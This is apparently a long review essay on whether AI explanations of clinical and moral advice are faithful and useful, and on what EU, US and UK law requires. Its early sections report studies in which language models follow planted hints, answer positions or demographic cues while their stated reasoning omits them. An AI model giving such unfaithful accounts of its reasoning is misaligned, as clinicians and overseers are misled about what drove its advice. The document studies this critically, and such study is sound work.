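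Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave reasons for the wrong answers.

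Chen and colleagues extended the test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues applied such tests to medicine. They gave 100 questions from a medical exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. When they added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did, but Claude still followed wrong hints about as often as the others. Unlike Turpin and colleagues, they found that the position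 of the correct answer made almost no difference.

They also tested whether the facts a model cited affected its answer. Each reasoning step had to quote a phrase from the question, and the researchers blacked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the stated steps did not drive the answers.

The hint test is stronger evidence than the removals. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which all point to the same rare syndrome. A model that used all four facts could still reach the diagnosis after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single phrases can miss the combined effect of several facts. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but ChatGPT had only eight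 wrong answers to correct. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models because the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

These were exam questions with correct answers. A similar test for moral verdicts could add to the transfusion case a statement that the senior consultant favours giving blood. If the model then recommended a transfusion and wrote only about the value of saving life, its explanation would leave out the consultant's influence. This would matter particularly to the doctor, because she might take the advice as an independent second opinion when it only repeated the consultant's view.

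Influences can also be too small to notice in any single answer. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models, most of them small, to choose among five invented family doctors. They varied the doctors' ratings, fees, names and other details at random and collected about 40,000 answers. A woman's name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points. Names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with names that suggested a white one. Being listed first raised it as much as an $11 cut in the fee. Yet the models mentioned gender or ethnicity in no more than 0.03% of their stated reasons.

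An effect of 2.5 points is about one choice in 40. For most of the other choices, "she has excellent reviews" may have been a faithful reason. Nobody could find the exceptions by reading the explanations one at a time. Gillani and Baig conclude that rules requiring models to explain their choices would not expose such effects, and that people need to test the models' behaviour.

### Does a missing hint make an explanation false?

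According to Barez and colleagues, the steps in a faithful explanation must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They do not expect the explanation to describe every internal computation. An explanation that omits a planted hint leaves out an important cause, but some of what it includes may still be true.

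*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a consultant's opinion might lead a model to pay more attention to a patient's good prognosis, which then affects its advice. An explanation that mentioned only the prognosis would be incomplete, but it would still give a real reason for the advice. The experiments used three small and medium-sized models and general reasoning questions, so they do not show how often this happens in the models that doctors use. Barez and colleagues accept that tests with hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

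The missing cause matters little to a doctor who only needs a good reason to give the husband, but it could be the most important thing about the explanation for a hospital that wants to know whether the model will advise the next patient properly.

Tests with hints also differ from ordinary use. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that whether a model acknowledges a planted hint is a narrower question than whether its reasoning is faithful in general. Most doctors won't put a suggested answer in the question, but they might mention what the family wants or what a colleague has already decided, and these can act as unintended hints.

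Researchers often overlook these problems. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on that reasoning accurately describing how the model worked.

### Causes inside the model

None of the studies of moral choices shows what happened inside the models. VALUEPRISM estimates weights that roughly reproduce a model's choices, but the model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Hosseini and colleagues read the text that accompanied the choices, and Kasat and colleagues compared justifications with choices. Tests that change the input can show that a fact affected the answer, but not how.

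Barez and colleagues describe an arithmetic example in which researchers examined a model's internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done. A model's explanation of a moral judgement could be wrong in the same way, although one arithmetic example cannot show how often that happens.

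There is some evidence that models represent moral concepts internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that detected broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. But detecting a concept does not show that the model used it. A model might represent the woman's refusal and still base its advice on her age.

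*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* leaves open whether models' decisions depend on internal representations of the four principles. To answer this for the woman's case, researchers would have to find the activity in the model that represents her refusal, alter only that activity, keep the case notes the same, and see whether the advice changed.

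## Whether explanations help clinicians catch bad advice

Even an unfaithful explanation would be useful to a hospital if staff who read it followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. To test this, researchers need to measure separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. A survey in which staff say they trust a program more when it gives reasons doesn't measure either rate.

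Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions without making staff any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 patients, and 75 of the verdicts are right. Without explanations, staff follow 60% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. They decide correctly for 55 patients, by following 45 right verdicts and rejecting 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 80% of each and decide correctly for 65 patients, but they also act on 20 wrong verdicts instead of 15.

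*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a mild version of this. Explanations in words raised appropriate reliance, the rate at which people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

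Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report the most direct experiment on moral advice in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023, they asked people online whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, each person read advice written by ChatGPT. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

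| Named source | Argument given | Called pushing right after advice to push | Called pushing right after advice not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a large effect, but including an argument made no significant difference to that effect. People did find advice with an argument more plausible, rating ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings alone would have given the false impression that the arguments increased the advice's effect.

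ChatGPT sometimes advised pushing the stranger and sometimes advised leaving him alone, so the experiment tests resistance to bad advice whichever choice is right. If pushing him is wrong, the bad advice was to push, and 70% of people agreed with it when it came with an argument, compared with 77% when it didn't. If pushing him is right, the bad advice was to leave him alone, and the figures are 73% and 77%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the arguments helped people resist bad advice. Some people would have given the same answer without any advice, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group that received none.

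Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any way out of a distressing choice and find reasons for it afterwards. A simpler possibility is that a few sentences of argument had little to add, because anyone who reads about the bridge can see that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man to his death is killing him. But clinical advice may contain something the reader has missed, as when the ethicist pointed out to the nurses that the 17-year-old's drugs would work in the long run only if he cooperated.

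Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. In their third study, 663 British adults rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale, before and after a system called AdviceAI recommended the selfish option. Some participants read sensible reasons for that option, some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and some read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, of similar length.

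The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. Across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it, but they conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough".

So explanations can expose bad advice when the reasons are obviously silly. This partly supports Muralidharan and colleagues' hope that a doctor would spot a nonsensical justification for giving asthma patients milder treatment. However, AdviceAI recommended the same thing to everyone, so the experiment shows that people notice bad reasons but not whether they notice bad advice. A language model's bad advice usually comes with sensible reasons. The mistake in ChatGPT's answer about the caesarean lay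 in one ambiguous phrase, and readers would have needed to do far more than check for absurd reasons to find it.

In the second study, 490 people first tried AdviceAI on everyday problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers, such as telling someone with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, these people rated its advice at −33.4, while those who got useful answers rated it at 38.0. Yet its later moral advice influenced both groups about equally. This also counts against the argument that staff who are free to ignore a program will follow it only when they already agree. The participants who got useless answers were free to ignore the system, and had just rated it poorly, but its moral advice still changed their answers. However, they had nothing at stake, and a nurse with a real patient might be harder to influence.

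### How people rate a machine's moral advice

A larger group of studies measures how good people think the advice is. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

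Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, presented advice from GPT-4 and Appiah to a panel closer to an ethics committee, made up of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Eleven of them chose between the two sources without knowing which was which, and picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. With so few experts, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Business administration students and members of the public also took part, and across all three groups, participants chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

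In the main study, 642 members of the public saw similar dilemmas. Before reading any advice, they chose a human expert over a system like ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. This fell to 53.2% among people who read both answers with the sources labelled, and to 46.3% among those who read them without labels. Reading the advice therefore seems to remove much of people's reluctance to take it from a machine. That would help a hospital whose staff ignore a good program, but the study included no deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether readers would become equally willing to accept bad advice.

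Ratings also depend on things that have little to do with whether the advice is right. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of human writers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the writing style produced the difference and notes that the human writers were undergraduates. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from health care that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical advice depends on how intelligent it seems, which its voice can affect. A doctor who reads a fluent paragraph about the woman refusing blood may be responding to the writing style rather than the quality of the advice.

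### What happens when diagnostic advice is wrong

Experiments on diagnosis offer much more evidence from clinicians, and they can include advice that researchers know is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

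*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from such errors. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states made diagnoses from nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images that highlighted the areas the model had used.

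Compared with unaided diagnosis, a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though they made the model's fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

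An explanation can therefore reveal the cause of an error and still not help the reader. The contrast with AdviceAI's sentient laptops suggests that the form of the explanation may matter. A patch of colour on an X-ray leaves the clinician to work out how the model interpreted that region, whereas a sentence such as "this patient has pneumonia because her bones are thin" would be harder to miss. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

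Later evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often, but in two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for "appropriate trust", so that clinicians accept only advice that deserves it.

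High ratings for trust or usefulness do not show that explanations improve decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a survey of 97 clinicians that found high trust in one kind of image-based explanation. It also covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how far they followed the advice.

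*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns of a "white box paradox," in which a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice can create undeserved trust in the system.

### Do written steps help radiologists?

The trial most relevant to language models appears encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

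Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong diagnoses do not show that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, although the paper concludes that they did. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the steps. When they saw only the diagnosis and a brief text, they accepted a wrong diagnosis 25.0% of the time if the text was correct and 30.6% if it was not.

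The model was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases compared with 75% without them. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the steps and 89.6% without, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Another analysis, which adjusted for the model's mistakes, still favoured the steps. The steps may therefore help a little, perhaps by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

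Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, accepting its first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The formats were not always wrong about the same patients, so harder cases may explain some of the difference. Still, a hospital that plans to show staff several views of a moral question should test whether this makes them think harder or only makes the first view look better considered.

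### Cardiac arrest alerts that dispatchers ignored

Correct advice can also fail because people ignore it. The Copenhagen system for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls did well on recordings. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested it on live calls in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When the model detected a possible arrest, a computer randomised whether the dispatcher would see an alert, which included no explanation.

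The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.15). They were also no faster with alerts, although the model typically raised one about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 22 arrests.

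The trial did not test why dispatchers ignored the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations could have played a part, and also mentions poor training, low trust and false alarms. About 82% of the alerts were false, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt any one of them. The trial could also hardly have shown the ten-point improvement it was designed to detect, because dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests. A third group whose alerts quoted the words that triggered them, such as "he's making a snoring noise", would have shown whether reasons help dispatchers pick out the true alarms.

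### From diagnosis to ethics

The human weaknesses in these experiments probably carry over to moral advice and may be worse there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check, and moral verdicts are especially hard to check. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A nurse who relies on METHAD's questions could make the second kind of error by never asking whether the woman refusing blood is afraid of her brother.

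Explanations could still help more in ethics than in diagnosis. A radiologist can find an explanation convincing and be wrong, because the reasoning does not determine whether there is a tumour. By contrast, a nurse who has confirmed that the woman is competent, informed and free from pressure has checked most of what makes the advice right. This benefit depends on nurses examining the reasons, which the participants in the laptop experiment do not seem to have done.

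Radiology researchers can score each answer against an established diagnosis, but an experimenter in ethics must first decide which advice is bad. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks. The most useful cases are those on which ethicists agree but busy clinicians often go wrong. If an experimenter used only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a competent patient's refusal of blood, most clinicians would reject the bad advice without help, and explanations would have little to improve.

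### A study that could settle the question

Such a study would randomly assign doctors and nurses to five groups and give them all the same cases.

| Group | What staff see besides the case | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Shows how staff decide unaided |
| 2 | The verdict | Shows the effect of bare advice |
| 3 | The verdict and a neutral restatement of the case | Separates the effect of reasons from that of extra text |
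| 4 | The verdict and an argument for it | Tests the explanation |
| 5 | The verdict, the argument for it and the best argument against it | Tests whether hearing both sides helps |

The 60 dilemmas that Mitsuyama and colleagues wrote could supply some of the cases, since three researchers have already annotated their difficulty and the principles involved. Ethicists from several hospitals would judge the cases independently, without seeing any machine's answer. The study would keep 24 cases that clinicians in a pilot often got wrong and on which at least 90% of the ethicists agreed.

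The verdict would be right in 16 cases and wrong in eight. Every group would see the same verdicts, so accuracy would not vary between formats as GPT-4's did in the radiology trial. A language model would write equally persuasive arguments for the right and wrong verdicts. In four of the wrong cases, the argument would contain a checkable factual error, such as calling a patient competent when the notes record delirium. In the other four, the facts would be correct but the moral reasoning would be faulty, such as treating a daughter's own wishes as evidence of her father's.

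*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers secretly gave doctors scrambled explanations for insulin doses in ten cases, to see whether the doctors trusted the explanations blindly. A study of moral advice could do the same if it used invented patients and gave participants a full account afterwards.

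The main outcome would be the share of wrong verdicts that staff follow in group 4 compared with group 3. The share of right verdicts they follow would be reported beside it. Explanations help if staff follow fewer wrong verdicts without rejecting more of the right ones. If staff follow more of both, the explanations only make the advice more persuasive. To test whether staff had understood the reason or only accepted it, researchers would also ask them to write a few sentences to the patient's family about each decision, and then to decide a similar case without advice. Ethicists would grade the writing without knowing which group it came from.

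Suppose staff follow 40% of the wrong verdicts in group 3, and the study needs an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. That takes about 350 decisions per group if the decisions are independent. But decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each person sees eight wrong verdicts and the correlation between their decisions is a modest 0.2, the study would need about 105 people per group, or 525 in all. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians, so this is feasible. A separate trial could give the cases to whole ethics committees, whose members might catch one another's mistakes.

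For contested cases, the experimenter could do as in the bridge experiment and tell a randomly chosen half of the staff that the program recommends treatment and the other half that it recommends against it. Since no answer would count as correct, the experimenter would measure how far apart the two groups' judgements end up, with and without arguments. If arguments widen the gap, they are influencing staff on questions where reasonable people differ, and a hospital would have good reason to show the arguments for both sides and leave out the verdict.

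## What law and professional duty require clinicians to explain

Hospitals must consider more than how well an explanation helps their staff, because patients and regulators can also demand one. A hospital that gave only the number 0.13 would satisfy none of the rules that might apply to the woman who refuses blood. Some of these rules require information about the system, such as which facts affected its output. Others require reasons for the decision, which a doctor can sometimes give without knowing how the system works.

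| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Would a table of weights do? | Would a generated argument do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | Whoever is responsible for an automated decision, to the person affected | The system: how it used her data | Only if someone puts it into plain words | Only if it describes what the program did |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Developer to hospital | The system: how to interpret its output | In part | In part |
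| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Hospital to patient | Both: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Only if the doctor decided on those grounds |
| Exemption from device rules (US) | Developer to doctor | Mainly the system: the basis of its recommendation | In part | In part |
| Informed consent (UK) | Doctor to patient | The decision: its risks and the alternatives | No | Yes, if the doctor has checked it and discusses it |
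| Duty of candour (UK) | Hospital to patient | What happened, including the program's part in it | In part | Only if it is faithful |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase requires.

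A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

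If a hospital let a program like METHAD decide about transfusions by itself, a list of 54 weights would fail the Court's test, but a sentence based on them could pass. With the invented map, the hospital could tell the woman that the program would have favoured the transfusion if the doctor had rated her capacity at 0.5 instead of 1.

A generated argument satisfies the right to an explanation only if it accurately reports what the model relied on. The text telling Hal that chemotherapy would spoil his appetite would not meet this requirement, because the model had relied on his badminton. Explaining how badminton affected the recommendation would meet it and would also help Hal contest the recommendation. The Court treats helping people contest decisions as the main purpose of the right.

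A company can't refuse all explanation by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see.

This right may not apply when METHAD is used as its developers intend, because the doctor makes the decision. But the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*. By analogy, the right might apply if a doctor always follows METHAD's score, but not if she weighs it against her own judgement. A patient's right to an explanation would then depend on how far the doctor defers to the program, which the patient has little chance of finding out.

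### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires their developers to give hospitals and other users the information they need to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, conclude from the two articles that medical decision support must either use an explainable model or add a post hoc explanation method.

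The wording seems to allow a broader reading. A doctor could interpret a METHAD score correctly, at least in one sense, if she knew what the scale means, how often the program agrees with ethicists on cases like hers, and that a middling score may only reflect missing information. She could learn all this without LIME or readable weights, but it wouldn't tell her why the program advised against this transfusion. A generated argument could even make her interpretation worse, for example if it were worded confidently when the score was only 0.51.

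Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. A patient can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if a hospital bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this covers decisions that people make with a program's help. A doctor who has never seen the program's weights could still truthfully explain that it advised against the transfusion and that she agreed because the patient is competent and has refused. But if she had followed the program's score without any reason of her own, the score would be the main element of the decision, and she could explain little else about it.

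However, the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Medical devices fall under Annex I. A program that advises on transfusions could therefore count as a high-risk medical device without giving the patient any right under Article 86. A program that prioritises patients in an emergency department might give her that right, because Annex III includes emergency triage. Both programs could affect whether she lives, so the difference is hard to justify to a patient.

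In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed rules, so in December 2026 a hospital can't yet rely on Article 13 to get information about a program like METHAD.

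Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet, so it is unclear who can use the right before December 2027. The duties due in 2028 may also change, because the new regulation lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where other product law already protects people equally well.

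### The American test for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Under a law passed in 2016, decision support is exempt if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The current version of this guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Software qualifies if it:

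- does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
- supports a health professional's decision without directing it
- lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that fails the test isn't banned, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

None of the FDA's examples concerns ethical advice. METHAD would probably meet the first criterion, since doctors type in its inputs, and the FDA accepts patient preferences as an input in one of its examples. The third criterion is harder to meet because the FDA prefers software that offers a list of options. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but in a moral dilemma more than one option is usually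 clinically possible. A developer could argue that only one is appropriate once a competent patient has refused, but the program is supposed to supply that judgement.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including any missing inputs. Neither a system's complexity nor commercial secrecy excuses developers from providing this information.

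Two examples of failure show how much detail the FDA expects. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors can't see exactly which inputs it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the developers kept the training and validation data independent. Another ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

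For METHAD, this kind of basis would include the sources of its training cases and answers, the agreement figures for each type of case, and whether the developers kept the training and test cases fully separate. The weights would help show which variables affected the score.

All of this information about the system would help the doctor decide how far to trust the score, but it would not explain why the refusal should prevail. A clinical trial can be the basis for a drug recommendation because it is evidence that the drug works, whereas 75 per cent agreement with ethicists is evidence that the program predicts ethicists' judgements fairly well.

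The FDA's advice on showing how the logic applies to a particular patient is more promising. A program could match the woman's details to a professional guideline on informed refusal, since she is a competent adult who understands the consequences and has refused. The guideline would supply the reasons, and the match would show that they apply to her. Alternatively, the program could display the training cases closest to hers, much as the FDA expects the depression tool to identify the closest studies, which would suit a casuist, who reasons by comparing cases.

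A generated argument could provide reasons that the doctor can check, but the FDA would still expect information about data and validation. Developers may use other approaches if professionals can independently review the basis of the advice, so a developer could claim that the argument is the basis. This claim is somewhat persuasive for a moral verdict, because a sound argument shows why the verdict is right. But it changes the meaning of "basis" from what produced the recommendation to what justifies it, and the FDA's examples are mostly about what produced it.

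No explanation would exempt a program designed for the bleeding woman's emergency, even though such emergencies provide much of the practical case for ethics software. The FDA considers that professionals who must act urgently lack the time to review advice independently, and so rely more on automated suggestions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't said exactly when a decision is time-critical.

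### Informed consent before treatment

Consent law concerns the patient's choice, whereas the rules for devices and data mostly concern the program. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. The case concerned a birth in which the doctor had not warned the mother of a serious risk, and it did not involve AI.

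Sal needs to hear how much suffering chemotherapy is likely to cause, what palliative care would offer instead, and how likely she is to live until her daughter gives birth. A score or a table of weights would not give her this information. A language model could draft the explanation. If the doctor checked it and discussed it with her, Sal could give valid consent even if an opaque program had first suggested the treatment. This is close to the view that a justification should refer to the patient's own values, although a legal duty to disclose risks doesn't require the doctor to show that the treatment fits those values.

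For the woman refusing blood, the law both requires an explanation and provides a reason to give. A doctor needs her consent to transfuse her, so her competent refusal is a legal reason not to do it. The doctor can give her husband this reason regardless of the program's output. He may still ask whether the law is morally right.

### Candour after harm

The duty of candour requires health care providers in England to tell the patient when something goes wrong, apologise and give an account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that an opaque program can make a meaningful account impossible.

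In their invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, exhausted and mildly confused. A triage program rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, and the program relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Investigators can't find out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

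Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often don't know why a patient deteriorated, but they can usually explain what they thought at the time and why. Here the system's design prevents anyone from doing so. Ibrahim and Hudson define a meaningful explanation as one that covers the main features that drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known limits for patients like the one being treated.

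The duty itself probably doesn't require all three. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that it doesn't require certainty, and a hospital could truthfully tell this patient that a program rated her as low risk, that staff relied on it, and that nobody yet knows why it discounted her confusion. That would give her an account of the known facts. Their argument for a further duty to explain how the recommendation arose is ethical, and it is strong because citing the program's output is a poor answer from doctors who remain professionally responsible for the decision.

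The system may also be easier to understand than the case suggests. If the hospital can still run the program, it can enter the same record with a faster heart rate and see whether the estimated risk rises, then do the same with more severe confusion. This would give the patient the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice said could be enough under the GDPR, though it wouldn't reveal any medical reasoning behind the estimate. Ibrahim and Hudson want vendors to provide tools for such investigations.

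A moral verdict could lead to a similar investigation. Suppose a doctor records that a bleeding woman has full capacity when she is confused, the program returns 0.13, and she dies without a transfusion. In the invented map, the correct entry would have produced 0.95. The hospital should tell her husband about the mistake and the score it led to. An explanation based on the false entry, saying that her autonomy was respected, would hide the mistake from him.

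In the opposite case, where doctors transfuse a competent woman against her will, she may recover completely. The wrong is just as serious, but a duty triggered by safety incidents may not cover it well, because her medical record could show a successful treatment. She would be owed an explanation of why her refusal was overridden, and that explanation would have to give the reasons for the decision.

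### The argument that explainability is not generally necessary

Not everyone accepts that these duties require explainable programs. A 2025 review of 34 publications, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, concludes that the arguments for explainability count against opaque systems that decide alone, but not against those that advise a clinician. It criticises the literature for often confusing the two.

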